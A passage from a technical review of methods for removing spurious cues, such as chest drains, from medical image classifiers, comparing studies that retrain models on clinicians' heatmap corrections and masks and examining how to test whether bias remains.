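The recall figures do not fit a test set with 34 positive images, where each additional image found raises recall by 0.029. Two of the reported recalls are 0.320 and 0.323, and even allowing for rounding, a difference that small requires at least 250 positive images. If the usual 3% of images are positive, the test set would need more than 8,000 images, which is most of the subset. Shi and colleagues may therefore have reported averages. The result is more trustworthy than it seems if they averaged over several training runs, but it is not about pleural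 thickening alone if they averaged over several findings.

The source of the 100 focused images is also unclear. If the subset had the same proportions as the full dataset, the validation and test sets together would contain about 68 images with pleural thickening, so some of the 100 must have lacked the finding or come from the training set.

The physicians reviewed the test set before choosing images to annotate, and Shi and colleagues do not say that they removed the annotated images from the test. A model that has trained on some of its test images will usually score too high. The labels-only copy's AUC of 0.613 is evidence against a large effect, because thirty passes through labeled test images would probably have raised that score too. Still, choosing images only from the validation set or a separate pool would have removed the doubt.

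A quarter of the pleural thickening images (849 of 3,385) also show an effusion, so Shi and colleagues could have checked for bias by comparing recall on images with and without one, but they give only overall figures. They also give no separate results for the other 13 findings, although fine-tuning on 100 images chosen for one finding could have made the model worse at the rest.

Comparing labels with polygons is the right test, and the polygons did better here. Establishing how much they help would take a larger test set and several runs.

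### Twenty edited X-rays in IMIL

An earlier system changed the images instead of the loss. In *IMIL*, Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect tuberculosis on 530 chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on another 132 from the same hospital. Their method interrupts training once.

1. After 70 of 100 passes through the training data, the software finds the training images that the model gets wrong and picks the 20 wrong predictions with the highest confidence.
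2. For each one, a radiology resident sees the X-ray, the heatmap, the model's prediction and the correct label.
3. The resident selects the relevant squares on a 4 × 4 grid.
4. The software blacks out all the other squares and replaces the original X-ray with the edited one.
5. Training continues for the remaining 30 passes.

Three residents each corrected a separate copy of the model, in sessions of less than 30 minutes. Rao, Fisher and colleagues compared these models with an uncorrected one and with models trained using three automatic methods of altering images. CutOut blacks out a random square, CutMix replaces part of one image with part of another, and MixUp blends two images and their labels. The last column gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

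| Model | Accuracy | Correct out of 132 (approx.) | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.4% | 106 | 0.832 | 0.200 |
| CutOut | 79.7% | 105 | 0.817 | 0.201 |
| CutMix | 81.2% | 107 | 0.853 | 0.150 |
| MixUp | 83.4% | 110 | 0.878 | 0.161 |
| Resident 1 | 84.6% | 112 | 0.857 | 0.179 |
| Resident 2 | 83.5% | 110 | 0.853 | 0.175 |
| Resident 3 | 82.4% | 109 | 0.858 | 0.183 |

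All three residents' models outperformed the uncorrected one on every measure, which is encouraging for half an hour's work, but the differences are small. The best resident's model classified about six more X-rays correctly than the uncorrected model, and the third resident's about three more. With 132 test images, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

MixUp, which needs no clinician, had a higher AUC and a lower calibration error than any of the residents' models, and its accuracy was in the middle of their range. A hospital with a small dataset would have good reason to try it first. Rao, Fisher and colleagues suggest that clinicians' input might also improve MixUp and CutMix, but did not test either combination.

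CutOut was the main comparison because it also blacks out parts of images. IMIL scored 84.6% and CutOut 79.7%, but the resident's judgement may not account for the whole gap, because the methods differ in other ways. CutOut blacks out a random square covering about 5% of the image, while a resident who keeps one square of the grid blacks out 94% of it. IMIL also edits only the 20 hardest images, and only late in training.

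The residents' choice of squares may account for only part of the gain. After 70 passes, an X-ray that the model still gets confidently wrong may look unusual or have a wrong label, and blacking out most of it could help by reducing its influence. The paper doesn't include two closer controls that would test this, one that blacks out random squares in the same 20 images at the same point in training and one that deletes those images.

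IMIL is also poorly suited to catching spurious cues, because it shows clinicians only wrong predictions. Rao, Fisher and colleagues did not test for a particular cue. They illustrated the improvement in the heatmaps with four test images.

### Two example heatmaps

The smallest amount of feedback in these experiments is a pair of heatmaps, one good and one bad. *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023) uses a public Covid-19 dataset that sorts X-rays into normal, Covid-19, lung opacity and viral pneumonia. All the viral pneumonia images come from children aged one to five, whose bones are still growing, so a model can recognise "viral pneumonia" from the ends of the upper arm bones at the shoulder.

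An earlier project had collected marks on 3,000 X-rays to deal with this dataset. Hagos and colleagues wanted something cheaper. They looked through the trained model's heatmaps and chose one that concentrated on the lungs and chest and one that concentrated on irrelevant areas such as the shoulders. Further training then pushed the heatmap of every image towards the good example and away from the bad one:

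penalty = max(distance to good − distance to bad + 1, 0)

If an image's heatmap is 5.0 away from the good example and 5.4 away from the bad one, the penalty is 5.0 − 5.4 + 1, or 0.6. If training changes the distances to 4.5 and 5.9, the result is −0.4, so the penalty becomes zero. The software multiplies each heatmap by its X-ray before measuring the distances, so that the comparison also reflects what the image shows.

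Hagos and colleagues trained on 3,200 images and tested on 800. They scored each heatmap by measuring how much of its brightest 5% fell inside the lungs, using lung outlines that came with the dataset.

| Model | Test accuracy | Brightest part of heatmap inside the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 32% |
| After training on the two examples | 90% | 35% |

Errors doubled, from about 40 to 80, while the heatmaps improved by only three points. About two thirds of the heatmaps' brightest area still lay outside the lungs.

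The fall in accuracy does not by itself mean that the correction failed, because the test images contain the same cue as the training images, as they did for Schramowski and colleagues' sugar beet classifier. But Hagos and colleagues had no test without the cue. X-rays of healthy children would have provided one, because a model that relied on age would tend to label them as viral pneumonia. Without such a test, their other explanation, that the two examples were poorly chosen and damaged the model, is just as plausible.

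Using one good heatmap as the target for every patient is also a problem, because pneumonia can appear in different parts of the lungs and this penalty favours heatmaps that resemble the one example. And a child's chest differs from an adult's in size and shape, so a model could probably estimate age even if it looked only at the lungs.

### Simulated dermatologists

Kadir and colleagues used existing masks in place of dermatologists' corrections. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned on 80% of the dataset, so it provides little evidence about small amounts of feedback. Adding the masks to the labels slightly improved the heatmaps and left average sensitivity unchanged.

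That unchanged average hides a shift between the three kinds of lesion.

| | Labels only | Labels and masks |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sensitivity for ordinary moles | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Sensitivity for benign keratosis | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The model with masks recognised slightly more melanomas but far fewer ordinary moles. Because moles make up about three quarters of the original images, accuracy fell by ten points. A dermatologist might accept more false alarms in exchange for finding more melanomas. Kadir and colleagues report only one result for each version, so the shift could also be due to random variation between training runs.

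In a second experiment, closer to how a clinic would use such a system, Kadir and colleagues supplied the feedback in 20 batches of 238 images and fine-tuned the model after each batch.

| Loss | Accuracy after batch 1 | Accuracy after batch 20 | Overlap after batch 1 | Overlap after batch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Masks only | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
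| Labels and masks | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

With both kinds of feedback, 19 further batches raised the overlap by 0.02 and average sensitivity from 0.66 to 0.70. If a dermatologist had drawn the masks, that would be a small gain for more than 4,500 drawings. The amount of feedback probably wasn't the main obstacle, since the weight on the masks was only 0.3 and the heatmaps moved more when the model trained on masks alone.

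### DWARF and the cost of masks

In *DWARF*, Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues (2024) describe bringing clinicians into the training loop, but they too used existing annotations. Their datasets contain between 1,000 and 10,000 chest X-rays with boxes or outlines, and they trained on all of these annotations instead of a small selection.

DWARF starts from a vision-language model that can already link the name of a disease to a region of an X-ray, then trains on one disease at a time. For each disease, a small extra component turns the model's raw attention map into an outline, which training compares with the expert's outline. When this component started from random values, it tended to highlight the same area in every image. The researchers therefore set it to pass on the original map unchanged at first, so that training would refine what the model already highlighted.

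On ChestX-Det, a dataset with 13 findings, DWARF outperformed GAIN, an earlier method that also trains on labels and masks. DWARF's AUC was 81.9%, compared with 80.9% for GAIN, and its F1 was 53.7%, compared with 48.6%. The best overlap between the maps and the experts' outlines was 18.2% for DWARF and 13.9% for GAIN. Both methods had the same masks, so these gains reflect a better way of training on the masks rather than the value of having them.

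In another comparison, the researchers replaced the experts' outlines of seven common findings with outlines generated by segmentation software. AUC fell from 87.2% to 84.7%, slightly below the 85.2% that GAIN reached with human outlines. The resulting maps still matched the experts' marks fairly well, with an overlap of 31.7%, compared with 38.6% for DWARF with human outlines. A hospital could perhaps use software for most images and have clinicians outline only those where it fails, but the researchers didn't test that combination.

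Only two clinicians judged DWARF's results. They compared its maps with another model's on 20 X-rays, without knowing which model had produced each map. One preferred DWARF's maps in 15 cases and the other in 18. The other model had not trained on any of the outlines, so the comparison shows that clinicians prefer maps from a model trained on masks, but not that they would prefer DWARF to GAIN. Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not validated how well DWARF transfers to new settings or learns from a few examples, the two abilities that matter most for a small set of corrections.

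### Newer tests with few examples

Later work has mostly kept the stored masks and improved the experiments that use them. Wang, Uddin and Santosh, whose selection method combined uncertainty with attention error, also tested whether masks help a classifier that compares each new image with only a few labelled ones. The classifier averages the internal features of one, three or five images per diagnosis and assigns the new image to the diagnosis with the nearest average. This process is repeated during training with many sets of images, so the model sees far more than five images per diagnosis in total.

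The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the masks added or removed.

| Dataset | 1 image per diagnosis | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | +3.8 | +4.6 | +2.8 |
| VinDr-CXR chest X-rays | −0.4 | +2.2 | +19.9 |
| Covid-19 chest X-rays | −1.4 | −1.7 | +11.1 |

On chest X-rays, the masks made little difference with one or three images per diagnosis and a large difference with five. The figures are too inconsistent to conclude that masks need a minimum number of examples to work. With three images per diagnosis on VinDr-CXR, the method's best result in the main comparison was 56.5%, but it reached 73.3% in a separate test of the loss weight. That 17-point difference is almost as large as the biggest gain in the table.

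The evidence from the brain scans is firmer. Over five training runs with five images per diagnosis, accuracy averaged 91.6% with masks and 89.2% without. The standard deviations were 2.1 and 2.8 points, so the benefit is probably real but modest.

*On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that included three of the DWARF researchers, tested whether masks also make a model fairer. The team trained models to detect lung nodules and masses, effusion, and edema (fluid in the lungs), varying the share of expert-marked data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points. They ran each experiment five times and tested the models on chest X-ray collections not used in training. Performance on these outside images improved for all three findings.

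The fairness results are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. They measured gaps between men and women and between age groups, and report that masks improved 27 of 30 comparisons. The published table shows only 24 improvements. Six of the 30 comparisons, all improved, measure how well the heatmaps match the experts' marks, not fairness. Of the 24 fairness gaps, 18 narrowed and six widened. For AUC, which Luo, Zhou and colleagues consider the most relevant measure, three gaps narrowed and three widened. The table highlights some of the gaps that widened as improvements, so it may contain misprints.

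Fairness improved as the marked share of the training data rose to 75%, then got worse at 100%. The researchers suspect that marking all of it constrains the model too much. Even the lowest share they tested, 25%, is far more than a clinician could mark in a few sessions.

They also replaced the experts' marks with random shapes in random places. The models performed worse, as expected, but the fairness gap between men and women also narrowed. The gap can narrow because a model gets worse for everyone, or because it loses information that happened to favour one group. A narrower gap after correction is therefore weak evidence that the clinicians' marks removed a spurious cue, and performance on outside data has to hold up as well.

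### Which studies tested at another hospital

A model can score higher on an internal test by keeping a spurious cue, but only one of the studies compared here clearly includes an external test.

| Study | Source of the corrections | Amount of feedback | Repeated runs | Test on outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Physicians | 50 or 100 images | None reported | No |
| Rao, Fisher and colleagues | Three radiology residents | 20 images each | One model per resident | No |
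| Hagos and colleagues | The researchers | 2 heatmaps | None reported | No |
| Kadir and colleagues | Stored masks | 20 batches of 238 images | None reported | No |
| Luo, Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues | Stored marks | All marked training images | Spread reported | Not clearly |
| Wang, Uddin and Santosh | Stored masks | Up to 680 selected images | Five, on brain scans | No |
| Luo, Zhou and colleagues | Stored marks | 25% to 100% of training data | Five | Yes |

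The studies with the best tests used the most marks and did not involve a live clinician. The two in which clinicians corrected a small number of images had small internal test sets and did not repeat the corrections with the same person. No study in this group has yet had clinicians correct 100 images and then tested the model at a hospital that contributed none of them.

Better heatmaps on internal images are a poor substitute for that test. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and examined 303,768 decisions from each, at the original hospital and at sites in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on a relevant region of the chest, then checked whether that concentration helped identify wrong predictions.

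Adding the heatmap measure to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection, and never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relationship between a well-placed heatmap and a correct prediction reversed from one hospital to another, so a detector that used heatmaps became less reliable at a new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues did not correct their models with human marks, and training on such marks might strengthen the relationship. But a developer would have to show this at the new hospital before treating a better heatmap as a sign of a better diagnosis.

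## Why a corrected heatmap can leave the bias in place

Retraining on clinicians' marks depends on the assumption that if the heatmap covers the lesion, the model is diagnosing from the lesion. But a model may stop using a spurious cue while its heatmap still misses the lesion, or keep using the cue while its heatmap covers the lesion. If both can happen, moving the heatmap is neither necessary nor sufficient for removing the bias.

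Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) believed the assumption at first, but came to doubt it after testing it directly in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

### A test with the cue reversed

Viviano and colleagues built three datasets in which a cue accompanied the label during training. They reversed the link in the test images, so a model that relied only on the cue would score an AUC below 0.5.

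| Task | Cue in the training images | Training images | Region marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cross or two in a drawing | A small box, always in the left corner for one cross and in the right corner for two | 500 | The crosses |
| Enlarged heart on a chest X-ray | The source: 90% of the patients with the disease came from the PadChest collection and 10% from the NIH | 5,542 | A circle that leaves out the edges of the image |
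| Pneumonia on a chest X-ray | The direction of the X-ray beam: 90% of the pneumonia images had the same one | 2,696 | Boxes around the pneumonia |

They compared ordinary training with five methods that use the marked regions.

1. Masked training shuffles all the pixels outside the mask, so the model never sees what was there.
2. ActDiff gives the model both the full image and the shuffled copy, and penalises differences between its internal features for the two.
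3. Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those features whether the image was shuffled. The classifier learns to make it fail.
4. The gradient penalty is the one that Ross and colleagues introduced.
5. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.

They trained each model ten times. To score a heatmap, they kept as many of its strongest pixels as the mask contains and measured their overlap with the mask (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover). The overlaps below come from integrated gradients, a heatmap method that adds up each pixel's gradient as the image changes from black to its real values.

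| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

On the drawings, models whose heatmaps overlapped more with the crosses classified better, as assumed. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.

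On the X-rays, better heatmaps no longer went with better classification. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while its heatmaps moved further from the boxes, so the AUC could improve without a better heatmap. GradMask had the best overlap on the simplest kind of heatmap (0.17, up from 0.10), yet its AUC was no better than guessing. It had apparently stopped the model from following the beam direction without teaching it to recognise pneumonia. ActDiff greatly improved the heart heatmaps, but the AUC rose by only 0.03, less than the variation between runs.

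Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small datasets and large shifts, and the study has other weaknesses. On both X-ray tasks, the search for the best settings gave the gradient penalty the lowest weight allowed, 0.0001, so those results show little about the method. Unlike MEDebiaser, none of the five methods trains on a Grad-CAM heatmap. Hospital and beam direction affect the whole image, so they are hard to correct with a mask. The only small, separate cue in the study was the box in the drawings, and the heatmaps were a good guide there.

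In the main experiments, the validation images had the reversed link too, and the researchers used them to choose the weights and decide when to stop training. In an appendix experiment, the validation images instead had the same bias as the training images. ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia was then 0.83 in validation but 0.33 on the test, down from 0.68 in the main experiments. The weight had hardly changed (from 1.6 to 1), so much of the fall probably came from choosing the stopping point on biased images. A hospital that corrects a model and validates it on its own X-rays has the same problem, because its validation images share the bias of its training images.

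### Later evidence

Several later papers also found that heatmaps improve more reliably than predictions. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains models on outlines, reports that heatmaps improved consistently, while gains in task performance were modest and depended on the setting.

In *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022), Parmar et al. found that restricting a model to the abnormal region worked no better than ordinary training. Wider masks that included useful parts of the background improved results on out-of-distribution images, but the model beat ordinary training only when it also had more data. A tight outline can therefore exclude real evidence along with the spurious cue.

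*Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with a convolutional network on breast ultrasound. The transformer was slightly more accurate (88.8% versus 86.2%), but its most relevant patch fell inside the box around the lesion in only 7% of cases, compared with 69% for the convolutional network. On skin images, training the transformer to outline lesions as well as classify them raised its accuracy from 83.0% to 86.2%, while the share of patches in the right place fell from 39% to 27%. These tests used images from the same datasets as the training, so they show that higher accuracy can come with heatmaps that match the lesion less well, but not whether either model was biased.

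Even when predictions improve, the clinician's knowledge may not be the reason. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trained classifiers of everyday photographs to match masks made only from pixel brightness, and these classifiers outperformed the same ones trained without masks. Showing that experts' marks caused a gain therefore requires a comparison with uninformative marks.

### Cues that a mask cannot exclude

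A mask can separate a cue from the disease only if the two are in different places. A particular scanner's contrast affects every pixel, including those in the lesion. The same is true of traits such as a patient's sex, which the OSCAR audit looks for because clinicians can't see them in a heatmap.

Such cues also enter the network early. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added either faint noise or a small square to the chest X-rays of one class. They attached a simple classifier to each layer to measure how confidently the network could predict the label at that depth. With noise, the network was overconfident from the earliest layers, while with a square it was overconfident mostly in later ones. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has already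 combined the noise with everything else.

A cue can also lie inside the mask. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* blacked out everything outside the lungs before both training and testing. This is stricter than any attention loss, since the network cannot use pixels it never receives. Masking did not change performance on COVIDxB8, one of the two datasets. The four networks trained on it found 80% to 87% of the Covid-19 cases in its own test set but 43% to 71% of those in the other dataset. The paper attributes the remaining bias to differences in overall intensity, such as contrast and noise, which also exist inside the lungs. Masking made results more consistent for networks trained on the other dataset, though they still performed poorly.

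The problem applies only partly to the chest drain. A polygon around the pneumothorax may include the drain's tip, and a model could satisfy the attention loss by relying on the tip.

### Meeting the penalty while using the cue

A network can also reduce the penalty to zero while still using a cue that lies entirely outside the mask. Suppose the pneumothorax score depends on the brightness of the drain, from 0 (no drain) to 1 (clearly visible). The score rises by 3 points around a brightness of 0.5 and is flat near 0 and 1. If every training image has a brightness close to 0 or 1, the gradient is zero on all of them, so a gradient penalty is zero too. Yet erasing a clearly visible drain from an X-ray would lower the score by 3 points.

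*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows this with a two-dimensional example. A gradient penalty made the model insensitive to the irrelevant feature at every training point, but its decisions still varied with that feature elsewhere. The paper argues that the penalty works only if the model's output changes smoothly enough, and that enforcing this can reduce accuracy. It instead proposes limiting how much the output can change when the masked pixels change, which is harder when many pixels are irrelevant, as in an X-ray.

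*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) measured how much a model's output changes when the cue changes and how much it changes when the real evidence changes. The ratios below divide the first by the second, so a successful correction should lower them. Cert-R4 is one of several stronger methods in the comparison.

| Images | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Cert-R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
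| Digits with an added cue | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Skin images with an added cue | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Skin images from the ISIC collection | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Plants | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The gradient penalty clearly helped only on the digits. On the ISIC images, it reduced the effect of the cue more than 200-fold, but it reduced the effect of the real evidence by about as much. Cert-R4 did far better on both datasets with an added cue, but on the other two it barely changed the balance between the cue and the real evidence either.

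Heatmaps that show only positive evidence can also leave bias in place. Because Grad-CAM discards negative totals, a model could treat a background feature as evidence against the disease, and the attention loss would not penalize it. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* reports preliminary experiments with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a score back through the network to the pixels. Training on versions of LRP that ignore negative evidence gave no resistance to background cues. The paper's method, ISNet, uses a version that keeps both positive and negative evidence. The experiments compared kinds of LRP, so it is plausible that Grad-CAM has a similar weakness, but this would need a separate test.

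Heatmaps are also spatially imprecise, because each cell of the last convolutional layer draws on a much larger area of the image than the patch it covers in the heatmap. A bright cell over the lung can therefore carry information from outside the lung. Faruqui and Dubey's test could not have detected this, because it scored the same kind of heatmap that training had rewarded.

### Where location marks do help

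Many known cues are small objects, and for those the case for masks is much stronger. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) explains why with artificial images of 40 × 40 pixels. Each positive image contains a faint 8 × 8 abnormality and a more visible 12 × 12 cue. A single "positive" label for the whole image applies to all 1,600 pixels, of which the cue takes up 9% and the abnormality 4%. A mask of the abnormality labels only its 64 pixels as positive, so the cue no longer helps to predict which pixels are positive.

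Saab and colleagues then trained models to detect pneumothorax, with chest drains as the cue. They measured "robust AUC", which is performance when the cue no longer goes with the disease. It was 0.46 for models trained with image labels, 0.72 with boxes and 0.82 with outlines. For melanoma, it was 0.73 with outlines and worse than guessing with image labels.

These are large gains on the cue that clinicians most often use as an example. However, Saab and colleagues trained the models to output boxes or outlines, so finding the lesion was the task itself, whereas an attention loss adds a penalty to another task. Their theory also assumes that the cue and the abnormality don't overlap, which they acknowledge is only roughly true of drains. Annotation also takes a lot of work. They estimate that an image label takes one click, a box takes a few and an outline takes about 100.

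Training on heatmaps has also worked. In *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024) trained networks with a penalty that applied when their LRP heatmaps highlighted the image background. These networks beat several leading models at detecting Covid-19 on X-rays from outside sources. Taken with the failures above, this result suggests that the method can work when the cue is in the background and the heatmap accounts for evidence both for and against a class.

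### Methods that need no outlines

If a cue covers the whole image, developers can instead record whether each image contains it. Müller and Berens tested this on CheXpert chest X-rays, with effusion as the disease and the patient's sex as the cue. In 95% of the training images, sex and diagnosis were paired in a fixed way. They repeated the experiment on retinal scans, with drusen (small deposits under the retina) as the disease and an artificial distortion as the cue.

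Their disentanglement methods split the network's internal features into one group that predicts the disease and another that predicts the cue. Training penalises any statistical dependence between the two groups, which can be measured with distance correlation or mutual information. Rebalancing shows the network rare combinations of disease and cue more often. The table gives the AUC for the disease, averaged over five runs.

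| Training | Effusion, usual test | Effusion, link reversed | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Distance correlation added 0.01, far less than the variation between runs, but it did make the patient's sex harder to recover from the model's internal disease features. A simple classifier could predict sex from those features with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after both methods, where guessing gives 50%. Mutual information without rebalancing did as well as the combination but took 52 minutes to train, compared with three.

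The method didn't require anyone to outline the cue, which no clinician could have done. But it does need a label for the cue on every training image. Hospitals usually record a patient's sex, while someone would have to check each X-ray for a drain. Müller and Berens also warn that a model may switch to another cue. The gains were smaller when the link between the cue and the diagnosis was weaker in the training data.

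Boland and colleagues reduce the labelling further. They train a teacher network on a small set of images without the cue, then train a student network on the large biased set. In this method, called distillation, the student learns from the labels and from a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions, both at the final output and at intermediate layers.

In the main tests, the teacher used 20% of the images. The table covers pneumothorax, and the student's training set had a cue on every positive image and on no negative one. The recall gap is the difference in recall between pneumothorax images with the cue and those without it. The AUC comes from X-rays from another institution, and a model trained on clean data scored 0.74 on them.

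| Cue | Recall gap, ordinary | Recall gap, with teacher | Outside AUC, ordinary | Outside AUC, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Square in a fixed place | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Square in a random place | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The student matched the model trained on clean data at the outside institution, even when noise was the cue. The recall gap for noise remained large, but noise also degrades the image, and even the clean model had a gap of 0.13. Guidance at the intermediate layers mattered a great deal, since the gap for noise was 0.83 when the student copied only the teacher's final output.

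Part of the improvement may come simply from having clean images of the disease, since the ordinary model was trained on no pneumothorax images without the cue. The cues were also artificial. Still, it is encouraging that a teacher trained on only 56 clean skin images substantially reduced the bias. A clinician could choose that many images in far less time than it takes to outline thousands.

However, the clinician has to choose the teacher's images carefully. The student did noticeably worse when only 5% of the teacher's positive images contained the noise or the fixed square. With the less obvious random square, even 15% did little harm. For pneumothorax, the clinician would need to find untreated patients, and overlooking a single drain in 20 images could make the student worse. A teacher trained at another hospital also worked but needed more images.

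### Gaps between patient groups

If heatmap correction removes cues linked to sex or age, it should make a model's accuracy more equal across those groups. Luo, Zhou and colleagues reported that it does, although six of the 24 gaps in their table widened. The result depends heavily on how one measures a gap. The gaps here are differences between groups in percentage points, without and with experts' marks.

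| Finding and groups | AUC gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edema, age | 2.9 → 2.0 | 3.9 → 2.1 |
| Edema, sex | 1.1 → 0.2 | 2.7 → 2.1 |
| Nodule, age | 10.5 → 11.4 | 38.3 → 28.5 |
| Nodule, sex | 3.5 → 1.1 | 12.9 → 9.6 |
| Effusion, age | 3.2 → 3.8 | 17.4 → 11.3 |
| Effusion, sex | 0.21 → 0.23 | 2.1 → 1.5 |

Every recall gap narrowed, but only half of the AUC gaps did. A recall gap can narrow because one group's scores move past the threshold for flagging an image, without the model getting better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. This still benefits patients, since fewer cases in the worse-off group go undetected, but it is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using age or sex. The nodule figures are also imprecise because that test set has only 247 images.

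Even after the classifier was trained on the marks, its heatmaps hit the region experts had marked only 14% to 24% of the time. Random marks also narrowed the gap between men and women. Together, these findings suggest that something other than attention to the right anatomy may explain the smaller gap.

The marks seemed to help most when data were scarce. With a quarter of the training images, the recall gap was 3.8 points with marks and 8.4 without. With all the images, it was 2.1 points with marks and 3.9 without. But the AUC gap at a quarter of the data was slightly wider with marks (2.1 points) than without (1.7).

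### Tests that can detect remaining bias

Since a heatmap can't settle whether a correction worked, developers have to change the images and see what happens to the predictions.

Testing the model on images from another hospital is the best first check, because the developer doesn't need to know which cue the model relies on. Viviano and colleagues recommend validating on data from a different environment for the same reason. This test can miss a cue that hospitals share. Doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains instead of the pneumothorax itself could do well at every hospital.

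To catch that, developers need cases where only one of the cue and the disease is present. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) separated pneumothorax images with a chest tube from those without one. Its models had high recall on the first group and failed on the second. The test should also include patients who have a chest tube but no pneumothorax. Balancing the cue may not be enough. In Müller and Berens' effusion experiment, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.79 both on the usual test and when sex and disease were unrelated. Its dependence on sex became obvious only when they reversed the link and the AUC fell to 0.46.

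Covering the lesion tests whether a model can make the diagnosis without it. In *Mask of Truth* (2025), Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays. All their models trained on PadChest still scored above chance, whichever way the team applied the masks. Bai and colleagues found that a transformer's features separated the diagnoses more clearly with only the background of a breast scan as input than with only the lesion.

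A score above chance on covered images does not prove bias, because the background can contain real signs of disease, as Parmar et al. found. The cover can also reveal the diagnosis, since a hole cut along the edge of a tumour still shows the tumour's size and shape. A plain rectangle, placed on healthy images too, is safer. The most useful comparison is between the original and corrected models on the same covered images. If both score equally well, the correction probably did not reduce the model's use of the area outside the lesion.

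The opposite test leaves the lesion alone and covers or changes the cue. *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* uses the term "framing sensitivity" for predictions that change when the surroundings change but the evidence doesn't. For the drain image, a developer would fill in the drain with nearby texture and run the model again. As a control, they would fill in a same-sized area elsewhere, since the editing itself can affect the score. If the predicted probability of pneumothorax falls from 0.98 to 0.40 without the drain but stays at 0.97 in the control, the model is still using the drain, even if its heatmap lies entirely inside the radiologist's polygon.

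## How clinicians and engineers worked together, and how fast

A radiologist can recognise that a heatmap highlights a chest drain, but usually needs an engineer, who may not recognise the drain, to retrain the model. Correcting a classifier therefore depends on what the two tell each other and how much time each can give.

### The usual exchange

Shi and colleagues describe the usual collaboration as a cycle of bias and revision. Physicians label the images, engineers train a model on them, and the physicians check the results. When the physicians find mistakes, they explain them to the engineers, who adjust the training and send back a new version. Medical images are scarce, so engineers often can't add more and instead try to express the physicians' objections mathematically, for example by changing the loss function.

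Important details can get lost when clinicians explain a model's errors to engineers. For example, if a radiologist reports that a model misses too many cases of pneumothorax, an engineer could reasonably respond by giving that finding more weight in training. But if the model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, it may still miss untreated patients, because the radiologist described the errors but nobody identified their cause.

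Before building MEDebiaser, Shi's team held a focus group of about an hour with five physicians and four engineers, all of whom had worked with the other profession on medical machine learning. Teams rarely consult users this early. In *Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design*, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2021) reviewed 68 studies of imaging models meant to be understandable to their users. Clinicians and engineers wrote 33 of the studies together, but none of the 68 reported research into users' needs before the model was built, and only three tested the result with the intended users.

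The focus group named six problems, and MEDebiaser has a feature for each.

| Problem | What participants described | MEDebiaser's response |
|---|---|---|
| Images show several findings at once | A rare finding may turn up only a few times in several months, and related findings lie close together or overlap | A table and a diagram of how often findings occur, alone and together |
| Models learn too little detail | Engineers want annotated images, but physicians are often unwilling to spend the time | Polygons, but only on images that need correcting |
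| Medical knowledge is hard to pass on | Engineers misread medical terms and struggle to turn clinical rules into mathematics | Physicians draw what they mean on the image |
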